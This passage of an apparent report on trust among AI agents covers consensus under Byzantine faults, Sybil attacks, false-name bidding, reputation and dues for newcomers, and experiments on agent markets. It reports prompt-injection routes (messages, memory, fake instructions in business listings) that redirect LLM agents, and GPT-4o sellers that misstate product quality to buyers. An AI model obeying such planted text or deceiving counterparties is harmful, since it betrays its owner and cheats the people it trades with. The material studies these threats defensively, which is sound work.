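Insiders that work as designed are altruistic in this sense, even if nothing in their programs resembles kindness. Selfish outsiders are rational. Hostile outsiders are Byzantine, and so is any broken agent, whoever built it.

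The separation matters because the one-third limit is easy to exceed. Suppose one of a system's ten participants is hostile, six are selfish and three are altruistic. The system can tolerate at most three Byzantine participants. If the selfish ones skip some of their duties to save computing time and the designer counts them as Byzantine, there are seven. But the designer may be able to make those duties worth performing, for example by holding back a participant's requests until it has voted on everyone else's. The six selfish participants then comply, and only the hostile one counts against the limit.

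Aiyer and colleagues applied the model to a backup service in which participants store one another's data. A selfish participant would like others to keep its files while it deletes theirs. They assume that selfish participants don't collude, and they count any that do as Byzantine. They also assume that a selfish participant expects the worst from Byzantine participants when it decides what is in its interest. A participant with a more optimistic owner might benefit from deviating from the protocol.

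Other models classify faults by their effect instead of the motive. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, describe one called Basilic, in which "deceitful" faults mainly threaten to produce conflicting decisions and "benign" faults mainly threaten to prevent any decision. Agreement requires

n > 3t + d + 2q,

where t, d and q are the numbers of Byzantine, deceitful and benign participants. With one Byzantine participant and three deceitful ones, seven participants are enough. If all four were Byzantine, the system would need 13. A designer who can justify the milder classification therefore saves six participants, but one who is wrong about it loses the guarantee.

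### Agreement among language-model agents

These theorems show that suitable methods exist, but not that language models will find them when asked to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 models to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a number, and its only goal was to reach agreement. In each round it proposed a number with a justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

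When Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 trials without malicious agents, only 41.6% ended with all agents agreeing on one of the starting numbers. The larger model succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller one 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Warning the larger model that malicious agents might be present lowered its success from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none. When the researchers added malicious agents, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad value.

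Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a remedy from the 1980s on a similar task. Before an honest agent sees the proposals, ordinary code removes the B lowest and the B highest, where B is the number of malicious agents. Their groups had 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model. With two malicious agents and a typical randomness setting, the honest agents agreed in one of ten trials without the filter and in all ten with it. The filter also worked in every trial when it removed six values from each end, although there were at most four malicious agents. A designer may therefore need to know only an upper limit on the number of malicious agents.

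The malicious agents in this experiment did not know about the filter, and they pushed towards extreme values, which it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing values within the honest range. In both experiments, each malicious agent also had to send the same proposal to everyone. Neither experiment therefore tests the strongest attacker that the theorems allow, which can send different values to different agents, as the traitor does in the three generals' problem.

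Newer models do much better on some tasks. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families in groups with no malicious agents. Four agents each held one private fact about the coming week's work and had to estimate how many staff three jobs would need. The groups ended with an accurate median estimate and all members' estimates close together 91.7% of the time when agents could read one another's explanations, compared with 3.3% when they saw only numbers.

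In a harder task, six agents had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. Only 38.3% of the groups that shared explanations reached both an accurate median and agreement among their members. Claude Sonnet succeeded in all 40 of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in five. In another 30% of runs, the median was accurate but the members still disagreed, perhaps partly because Gao never told them to agree. A system that calculates the median in ordinary code can use such an answer without waiting for the agents to agree.

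The network's layout also affects how well it tolerates faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study that introduced faults into messages between agents. A flat network still completed 53% of its tasks, compared with about 3% for chains or hierarchies, because correct information could reach its destination by another path. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, notes that several malicious leaders in a row can repeatedly block agreement. Jo's design instead has worker agents answer in parallel while evaluator agents independently score and rank the answers.

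In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that groups of language-model agents can tolerate more malicious members than the classical limit allows, with good results even when six of seven are malicious. However, their malicious agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo in a group with GPT-4o mini. They chose ten questions per task that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong, then measured how often the group's answer was correct. A weak model may adopt a good argument when it sees one, which a malicious agent would not do. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also uses weak models as its faulty agents, but labels them "non-adversarial". The theorem covers participants that do whatever is most damaging, so neither experiment contradicts it.

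Reliable agreement doesn't make the decision right. He and Yu consider agents that vote on whether to permit a change to a company's computer systems. All of them may follow the voting rules and still approve a change that breaks the company's security policy, because they share a model, a prompt or a source of information. Suppose ten agents vote, seven votes are enough, and three agents are Byzantine. If four of the seven honest agents mistakenly approve a harmful change that those three support, it passes, even though the system was built to survive three Byzantine agents. He and Yu ask designers to estimate how many honest agents might approve the same wrong change, and to count a new agent as added protection only if measurements show that it makes such shared errors less likely.

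## Identity, reputation and the problem of newcomers

The voting rules and fault limits in the previous section are based on the number of agents, but their protection depends on how many separate parties control those agents. If one company runs seven of ten voters, it can pass any decision that needs seven votes. The designer of a closed system avoids this problem because they supplied every agent and can list them. In an open system, a stranger's messages show only that somebody is using a name. Ten names may belong to ten companies or to one company running ten copies of an agent. Copies of a language model with different instructions may write differently enough to seem unrelated.

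A party that poses as many agents, to gain influence or escape consequences, is carrying out a Sybil attack.

### Why strangers cannot prove they are separate

Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, under realistic conditions, a large system without a trusted authority cannot rule out Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many. A participant can learn about strangers from an authority, from its own tests or from other participants. Douceur assumes there is no authority and examines the other two sources.

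Two strangers can prove they are separate only by doing something one party could not do alone. A participant might test this by sending every name a different puzzle with a short deadline. The puzzle could be to find an input that a hash function turns into a number ending in many zeros. Finding one takes long trial and error, but checking it takes a single step. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve in time, so a party with 50 times that participant's computing power can solve 50 puzzles and enter under 50 names.

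The participant also has to test all the names at once. If it tests them one after another, the same computer can solve each puzzle in turn and support any number of names. A storage test is harder to cheat this way. The participant gives each name a large block of unique data to store, then asks for random excerpts as often as it likes. But the test works only if the data fills most of each computer's storage, which leaves little storage for useful work.

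Relying on other participants to vouch for names gives attackers more ways to gain extra ones. Suppose a participant accepts any name that ten accepted names vouch for. A party that already has ten names can vouch for as many more as it wants. Even a party with one weak computer can get several names if the honest members run their tests at different times. With 100 honest members, it can divide them into ten groups and pass each group's test under a different name, which gives it ten names, each vouched for by ten honest members. A system that can tolerate hostile control of a third of its names might then fail when a thirtieth of its parties are hostile.

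Tests of this kind still limit an attacker to as many identities as its resources can support, which may be enough when an attacker has little to gain. They cannot establish that each agent belongs to a different party. Douceur also points out that some systems depend on an authority implicitly. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and a change in how they are allocated can weaken the system.

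Appointing an authority to certify identities leaves the hardest part unsolved, which is ensuring that each party gets exactly one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certificates work only if this condition holds, and that Douceur offers no way to ensure it. The puzzles that websites use to block automated registrations don't help much either. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) notes that these puzzles make it harder for a program to register thousands of accounts, but a person can still register several by hand. In a system meant for AI agents, the puzzles would also shut out the honest participants, because they are programs too.

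### Bidding under false names

False names can defeat rules that otherwise make honesty the best strategy. The earlier auction for a single job, which paid the winner the second-lowest bid, belongs to a family called Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms. When several goods are for sale, the auctioneer accepts the combination of bids with the highest total. Each winner pays for the harm it causes the other bidders, which is the value they would have got without it minus the value they get with it. If every bidder uses only one name, each does best by bidding its true values.

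Suppose two goods are for sale. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 and bidder 2 values it at 8, and neither has any use for a single good. If both bid honestly, bidder 1 wins the pair and pays 8.

Bidder 2 now enters as two agents, each offering 10 for a different good. Their bids total 20, so they beat bidder 1's bid of 10. To find what the first agent pays, the auctioneer works out the best total the other bids could reach without it. That total is 10, either from bidder 1 or from the second agent. With the first agent present, the others' winning bids still total 10, because the second agent gets its good. The first agent therefore appears to harm nobody and pays nothing. The same calculation applies to the second agent, so bidder 2 gets both goods free.

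| Bid by each of bidder 2's agents | Total payment | Bidder 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 |

The seller loses 8, and the goods go to the bidder that values them less. The trick carries some risk for bidder 2, because if a third bidder offered 9 for one of the goods, bidder 2 would still win both with its bids of 10 but would have to pay 9 for a pair it values at 8.

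Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that no change to the payments can fix this completely. No auction of this kind can always give the goods to those who value them most and also make honest bidding under one name the best strategy for everyone. Their argument works with the following numbers:

1. One bidder wants the first good at 7, another wants the second at 7, and a third wants only the pair, at 12. The first two should win. Either could have bid barely more than 5 and still won, and the auctioneer could not have charged it more than that bid. If bidding 7 honestly is to be the best strategy, the price at 7 can't be higher, so each winner pays at most about 5.
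2. Now a single bidder values each good at 7 and the pair at 14, against a rival's 12. By using two names, it could recreate the first case and pay about 10. To remove the temptation, the auctioneer must charge it no more than that under one name.
3. Finally, a bidder values each good at 5.5 and the pair at 11. It should lose to the rival's 12. But if it claims the values in the second case, it gets the pair for about 10, so lying pays.

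The auctioneer therefore has to sacrifice some efficiency to guard against false names. It can sell the pair as a single lot at the second-highest price, where extra names can only raise what their owner pays. In the first case, though, the pair would go to the bidder that values it at 12, although two others would have got a total of 14 from it. Yokoo and colleagues also identify conditions in which the original rules are safe, such as a sale of identical goods where each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. The danger arises when goods are worth more together, which is often why several are auctioned at once.

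A bidder can also abandon a name after winning with it. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, one bidder offers 100 for goods A and B together, another offers 40 for A, and a third wants only B, which it values at 20. The third bidder would lose if it bid honestly, so it bids 60 for B under one name and 100 for A under another. Both bids win, at a price of 0 for B and 40 for A. The bidder collects B and never pays for A, abandoning the name that won it. Requiring a deposit of more than 20 from each name, forfeited for not paying, would turn this into a loss.

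### Checking only the names that matter

False names do even more damage in votes, because a party can keep adding names until its side wins. Conitzer and Yokoo report that when there are two options and anyone can create extra names at will, the best rule that gives nobody a reason to vote twice is to choose an option if the vote is unanimous and otherwise toss a coin. Under this rule, if 100 voters prefer one option and one voter prefers the other, each option has an even chance of winning.

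The operator can do better if names cost something. Suppose two tied options each have a 50% chance of winning, and each vote by which an option leads adds one percentage point to its chance. An extra vote is then worth at most 1% of the value the voter places on winning, so nobody would buy a second name that costs more than this. The drawback is that an option leading by 60 votes to 40 still loses 30% of the time.

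Identity checks make ordinary majority voting possible again, and the operator doesn't have to check everyone. If the vote is 60 to 40, the operator can ask 41 of the voters on the winning side to identify themselves. A party with several names can answer for only one of them. The operator removes any name that no one answers for and starts again with the remaining votes. Once 41 different people have answered, the result holds even if the other names are fake.

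The same method works in the auction. If the operator asks both of bidder 2's agents for identification, at least one has to drop out. The other can win only one good, and one good alone is worthless to bidder 2. In either case, honest losers never have to reveal who they are.

An operator can also look at how accounts are linked. A party can easily link its false accounts to one another, but strangers are less likely to accept links from them. The false accounts therefore tend to connect to the rest of the network only through their owner's real account, and the operator can refuse accounts that connect this way. Conitzer and Yokoo acknowledge that this sometimes excludes legitimate accounts that are poorly connected, as newcomers' accounts often are.

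### Reputation from experience and references

Even when every agent belongs to a different party, each agent still has to decide which others to deal with. Reputation systems use records of past conduct to predict future conduct. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents FIRE, a system in which each agent makes this prediction for itself by combining four kinds of information, without a central service that all the owners would have to trust.

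| Information | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | The agent's own past dealings | There is none for a stranger |
| Witness reports | Other agents that have dealt with the provider | Witnesses may be hard to find |
| References | Ratings that the provider collects from customers and shows to new ones | The provider shows only its best ratings |
| Rules about roles | The agent's owner, for example "trust agents from our own company" | Somebody has to write them for each setting |

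Ratings in FIRE run from -1 to 1, and recent ones count for more. An owner could set the system to give a rating from five days ago half the weight of one from today. A provider rated -1 five days ago and 1 today would then score (1 - 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.33. FIRE also estimates how reliable each score is, giving less weight to scores based on few ratings or on ratings that disagree.

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market where customers chose among providers of varying quality and each deal was worth between -10 and 10 to the customer. Customers that used only their own experience and witness reports gained an average of 2.57 on their tenth deal. Those that also saw references reached about 6 by their eighth. References spread information quickly because providers carry them, so customers don't have to search for witnesses.

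These results depend on all agents reporting honestly, an assumption that Huynh and colleagues call unrealistic for an open system. A dishonest provider could create 20 customer agents of its own and have each write it a reference. Digital signatures would prove which customers wrote the references and that nobody had altered them, but not that the customers were independent of the provider.

A provider with a bad record can also leave and return under a new name. If customers treat a stranger as average, any provider with a below-average score gains by doing this. An earlier system called SPORAS starts every newcomer at the lowest possible score, so a cheat gains nothing from a new name. But an honest newcomer then starts with the same reputation as the worst cheat, and Huynh and colleagues warn that this may discourage honest providers from joining.

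FIRE cannot score a provider that has just arrived with no references and no relevant role. Jin and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. A reputation system needs a minimum number of ratings before it can predict much. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a newcomer join an organisation that vouches for its members' quality, as a car dealer does by becoming a manufacturer's authorised dealer. This helps newcomers that can meet the organisation's conditions, but the organisation must then judge strangers itself.

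### Why honest newcomers pay for cheats

Some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when anyone can take a new name at will. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved this for a large population whose members are paired at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets -1. After each round, some players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is using it.

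If players cannot change their names, they can sustain cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous round. If they can change names freely, a player can defect every round and return each time as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates. That player gets a payoff of 2 every round, while honest players get 1.

To stop this, a new name has to be worth less than an old one with a good record. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers pay dues. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round, and let q be the probability that a veteran demands dues. A player that cheats another veteran gains 1 immediately. In the next round it would average 1 + 0.1q if it had kept its good name, but only 1 - 1.8q as a newcomer. The difference is 1.9q. Since the player has a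 90% chance of still being there, cheating stops paying once

0.9 × 1.9q ≥ 1, or q ≥ 0.585.

An honest newcomer therefore earns slightly less than zero on average in its first round. The veteran that defects gains some of what the newcomer loses, but the pair together gets 1 instead of 2. The average payoff across the population falls from 1 to about 0.95. If only 1% of players left each round, the loss would be about 0.5%, because fewer meetings would involve a newcomer.

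Friedman and Resnick show that a seemingly fairer rule, distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated, fails in a large population where players occasionally defect by mistake. With 10,000 players and an error rate of one in a thousand, about ten defect by mistake each round, so newcomers almost always arrive under suspicion. More generally, they prove that when such mistakes are rare but the population is large enough for them to keep happening, no stable pattern of behaviour produces significantly more cooperation than charging dues.

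Established members can impose dues on newcomers without being openly hostile. Friedman and Resnick describe online trades of collectible cards in which the trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope the other would reciprocate. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending goods, but send them to an established buyer immediately.

Under this model, an AI agent that its owner starts for one task and then shuts down would probably face distrust throughout its existence, because it never becomes a veteran. If its record belonged to its owner instead, the agent could start with a good reputation, but only if other agents could verify who owned it.

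### Fees, deposits and names that nobody can replace

If newcomers pay their dues as an entry fee, veterans can trust them from the start. But the same fee is a greater burden on poor owners than on wealthy ones. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which wealthy players value each unit of money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee must be at least 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating and paying to return. A poor player can expect to earn only 10 during its stay, so it never enters.

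A deposit is easier on honest owners than a fee because they get it back. It also deters cheating by an agent that plans to leave after its last deal and no longer needs a good reputation, provided the operator holds the money long enough for complaints to arrive. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a deposit, unlike a fee, requires a central authority to decide who has broken the rules.

The deposit required depends on how much an agent can gain before anyone stops it. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, defecting against a cooperator gains 8. An agent that can cheat 100 partners before the first complaint gains 800, so the deposit has to exceed 800 even if the agent is sure to be caught after that. Honest cooperation earns 2 a meeting, so a small entrant would have to tie up more than it could earn in 400 meetings.

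Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a name that its user can never replace. An intermediary gives each person at most one such name for each market or forum. Players defect against anyone who uses an ordinary name, so everyone has a reason to use the irreplaceable kind. Cooperation is then nearly complete, without dues or fees.

The intermediary can certify a name without learning whose it is. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a blind signature, with an envelope and carbon paper. A person writes a new name on a sheet, seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature and confirms that this person has not asked before. It then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet. The person now has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. The intermediary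 may still guess whose name it is if it appears in the market straight away, so the person should wait a while before using it.

The scheme holds users accountable without identifying them. A cheat's bad record stays with it within a market, but an honest user can keep its activities in different markets separate. The scheme assumes that each person already has one verified identity with which to sign the envelope. That assumption is harder to meet when companies own the agents, because one owner may have good reasons to run many agents and may also be able to register several companies. The intermediary would have to decide whether to count agents, companies or the people who control them.

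### What an AI agent's credentials prove

This infrastructure was still incomplete for AI agents in August 2026. Reid and colleagues recommended controls that month that depend on agent identity standards, and they listed those standards among the remaining gaps. The gap matters more in some of their three tiers of governance than in others. An organisation that runs every agent can issue the identities itself, and organisations that share a market can agree on an issuer. On the open internet, where they find no central governing authority, agents are in the situation that Douceur analysed.

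Proposals for identifying agents or holding their owners responsible combine several kinds of assurance, and each leaves something unproved.

| Assurance | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier with a digital signature | The same key signed all these messages | Who holds the key, and how many other keys they have |
| Credential naming the owner | An issuer has linked the agent to a person or company | How the agent will behave |
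| Irreplaceable name | The issuer has given this owner no other such name in this market | Who the owner is, and whether the agent is competent |
| Signed references | These customers gave these ratings | Whether the customers are independent, and what other customers thought |
| Deposit | The owner has put a known sum at risk | Whether cheating would gain more than that sum |
| Legal liability | An injured party may have a claim against somebody | Whether it can prove the claim, and whether the owner can pay |

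Verifying who owns an agent does not show that the agent will behave well. A dishonest company can prove its identity, and a well-known company's agent can misread a request. Huynh and colleagues illustrate the difference with security systems that grant access to anyone with the right certificates, such as a registered user with a valid credit card who wants to book a flight. These certificates protect the airline's booking system from unauthorized users, but they give a customer no evidence that a provider will do good work.

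A good record is better evidence, but it is attached to an agent's name rather than to the procedure that makes its decisions. An owner can replace the model behind an agent and keep the name, the credential and all the references. Huynh and colleagues simulated something similar by giving each provider a 2% chance per round of switching to a different level of quality. Customers using FIRE then gained about 4 per deal, compared with about 6 when providers stayed the same. FIRE's emphasis on recent ratings limited the damage, but ratings change only after some customers have had bad deals. If the credential also recorded the agent's model and version, customers could see when these changed, provided they could trust the owner to report it.

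Liability gives an agent's owner a reason to care how the agent behaves, although it doesn't predict that behavior. The reason is weak if victims seldom find out which agent harmed them or if the owner has little money. A market can help with the first problem by requiring agents to name their owners, and with the second by requiring a deposit. A market that requires both can therefore admit agents with no record, which it couldn't do if it relied on reputation alone.

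Those requirements burden some honest entrants more than others. A large company can post a deposit easily and is often already known, while an individual may have to reveal a legal identity and tie up scarce money to compete for the same work. Disclosure can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function without some anonymity. A company might also want anonymity so that rivals cannot infer its buying plans from its agents' enquiries.

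An operator can reduce these burdens by asking for no more than a particular risk requires. In a public vote, the operator needs to know that each voter is a different person, and an irreplaceable name can show this without revealing who anyone is. A market for large contracts may also need each agent to have a named owner, so that victims can recover their losses. For small jobs, the operator can cap how much a new agent handles, which limits what it could steal and so reduces the deposit it needs. The cap must apply to each owner rather than each name, because an owner with 100 names could otherwise take 100 small jobs at once.

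## Exploitation through messages and bargaining between language-model agents

An agent with a verified owner and a deposit at stake can still mislead the agents it deals with, and it has a new way to do so when those agents are language models. In the prisoner's dilemma, an outsider's move changes the insider's payoff but not the rule the insider follows. FairBot reads its opponent's whole program, but nothing in that program can make FairBot skip its search for a proof.

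A language-model agent receives both its owner's instructions and other parties' messages as text. It has to judge which parts to obey and which to treat only as information, and it sometimes gets this wrong. An outsider can exploit these mistakes to change how the agent makes decisions, and can profit from the decisions themselves. In the contract net, a false bid could mislead the manager, but the manager would still rank every bid by the same rule. If the manager were a language model, text in a bid could lead it to abandon that rule.

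*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* describes several routes by which outside text can have this effect.

| Where the text enters | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| A message or document the agent is reading | The agent departs from its owner's instructions, reveals data or misuses a tool (prompt injection) |
| Reference material it looks up | False information corrupts its reasoning |
| Its stored memory | A false record influences later tasks |
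| Comments on its draft work | It revises the work to suit somebody else's goal |
| A very long conversation | Its original safety instructions no longer fit in the text it can hold |

A false record in memory can do harm long after the outsider has left, which makes the harm hard to trace to the visit that caused it.

### When a system with one owner is open

Even if a company supplies every agent in its customer-service system, outsiders write some of the text that determines what those agents do when one of them reads customers' emails. Reid and colleagues would still place this system in their most closely governed tier.

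For practical purposes, a system is open wherever its agents read what outsiders write. An outsider's email is formally just an input to an agent's decision procedure and leaves the procedure itself unchanged. But the company cannot fully predict what its learned agents will do with an unfamiliar input, and an outsider can keep trying inputs until one produces the move it wants. The company then no longer knows how its agents will decide, which is the main advantage of a closed system. The influence can also spread, because the agent that read the email may pass its contents to other agents as a colleague's request.

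Outsiders can also take over a company's AI tools through ordinary hacking. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's own incident report. The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. In September, the attackers approached a second engineer with a fake job interview, which led him to install malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers.

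Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that no other step required a model. Neither Constantin nor Segal explains how the attackers used the tool. The attackers may have misled it with text, or used the engineer's permissions to give it orders. The theft is therefore evidence that whoever gains access to an insider's tools can use them, but not that messages alone can make such a tool act against its owner.

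### Customers' agents in a market of strangers

Experiments provide better evidence about messages. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent. The assistant searches a directory, exchanges messages with businesses, receives proposed orders and pays for one. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If an order meets every requirement, it is worth twice the average price of the items, and the customer gains that value minus the price paid; otherwise, the order is worth nothing to the customer.

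The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. When the directory returned the three best matches for each request, assistants running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. This shows that strangers' agents can trade well when the businesses are honest, as they were here.

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. They tried false credentials, false claims of popularity, alarming claims about competitors, and fake instructions to the assistant, in a milder and a stronger version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the manipulative business usually received fewer than one of a possible three payments, although the stronger fake instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much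 more vulnerable, and fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business.

A second weakness affected every model and required no deception. Assistants chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Even Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. Suppose a customer values a meal at $24, and three suitable restaurants offer it for $14, $12 and $10, in that order. An assistant that compares all three gains $14 for the customer, but one that accepts the first gains only $10. A restaurant that knows assistants favor the first proposal can charge more and invest in answering quickly instead of improving its food.

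The market could remove much of this advantage by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together, so that replying quickly would not help. The stronger models might then compare the proposals fairly, since they showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results. Qwen3-4B might not, because it chose the third of three identical restaurants 57% of the time.

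Giving the assistants more search results also led them to make worse choices. When the directory returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to reason minimally, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. An outsider might exploit this by registering many irrelevant businesses to crowd out competitors, although Bansal and colleagues did not test that.

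### Sellers that misdescribe their goods

The experimenters wrote the manipulative text in the Microsoft market, but language-model sellers can also start deceiving buyers without such help. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents played both sellers and buyers. Sellers chose the true and the advertised quality of each product, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. When only ratings restrained them, sellers misstated quality.

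Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with money, which they lost if a buyer challenged the claim and it proved false. Suppose a good product costs 6 to make and sells for 10, while a poor one costs 2. A seller that advertises the poor product as good makes 8, compared with 4 for an honest sale. If it loses a stake of 7, it makes only 1. The buyer receives the stake minus a fixed fee, so it has a reason to challenge false claims. These stakes reduced deception. Buyers also don't need to recognise a lie in advance, only to check the product afterwards.

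In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested buyers running newer models (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4) against a Sybil attack. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceiver controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and described poor cars as better ones, varying the writing style so that the sellers seemed unrelated. When a seller's reputation fell below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the deceiver replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

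With three false sellers, the deceiver took less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, though it ran three-quarters of the sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the fraud. They could have avoided more by systematically using reputations, which stayed near perfect for honest sellers and fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 for false ones. In a test with six false sellers and Gemini buyers, instructions to compare each price with the claimed quality and the seller's record cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%, while trade stayed at about the same level.

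### Bargaining between unequal models

An agent that detects every lie can still get a poor price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives evidence of this from a market in real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents sell their belongings and buy from one another, with $100 per person to spend. Each agent's instructions came from a short interview with the person it represented, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents traded in four parallel versions of the market. Only one led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

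In two of the other versions, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, when the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

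If a company's agents all ran Haiku, one of them buying from an outside seller running Opus would end up $2.68 worse off, on average, than if it had bought from another insider. The difference is exploitation to the extent that it comes from the buyer's readiness to agree, even though nobody lies or breaks a rule. The buyer may still gain from the trade, which makes the loss harder to notice.

People did not notice the difference. They rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where the midpoint of 4 meant fair. Of the 28 people who had each model as their agent once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. An owner would have to compare prices to detect this kind of loss, because asking customers whether they are satisfied will not reveal it.

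*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an earlier study, similarly found that larger models obtained bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. It also found that the seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's did.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, separate two things a stronger model might do: create more value and take a larger share of it. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew the demand for a product and the seller didn't, and they bargained over how much to deliver and how much to pay. Delay made a deal worth less to both sides.

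Stronger models accepted fewer contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest group accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group in none. A company can also prevent these losses with ordinary code that calculates the profit before its agent accepts. Like AMELI's filters, this check works whatever the other side writes, but it doesn't prevent the agent from accepting an unfairly small profit.

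A model's strength was a poorer predictor of its share of the gains when the models came from different companies. Within OpenAI's family, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. But when selling to other companies' models, Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept 27% of the gains, while Google's strongest Gemini model kept 48%. When both sides used the same company's models, buyers averaged 40% with OpenAI, 50% with Google and 70% with Alibaba. An outsider could learn which model a company uses to sell and then expect to pay less.

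The wording of a negotiation also affected the result. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share between two GPT-5-mini agents rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. The largest influence on the split was each side's patience, which was given as a number in the prompt and known to both sides. It accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design explained. In the Anthropic market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect after allowing for the higher prices such sellers asked. Models may respond more to the stated terms of a negotiation than to an instruction to bargain harder.

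*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that bargaining agents usually worked out what the other side valued but did not consistently use this information to get better terms. When only one side had the information, that side often made concessions for little in return. The agents seem to have treated the other side's wishes partly as something to satisfy.

### Teams with a faulty or hostile member

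Bargaining agents know the other side has different interests, but agents in a team usually expect each other to help, so a bad member can do harm without having to overcome suspicion.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) measured how much faulty agents reduced accuracy in teams running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The experimenters either rewrote an agent's role so that it would make subtle errors, or inserted errors into its messages. Average accuracy fell by about 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in teams of equals and 23.7% in chains, where each agent passed work to the next and later agents had only the damaged work to build on.

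The low figure for hierarchies conflicts with the study of message faults described earlier, in which flat networks did far better than hierarchies. The difference may come from where the fault occurs. A supervisor can compare a bad worker's answer with other workers' answers, but if the supervisor's own messages are faulty, the workers may have no other source. To choose a safe structure, a designer therefore has to consider which positions an outsider could occupy.

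In these older teams, letting agents challenge one another's work and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents made, according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). However, the faulty agents gradually lost track of their task of producing errors and gave priority to teammates who asked for corrections, whereas a hostile agent would have defended its errors.

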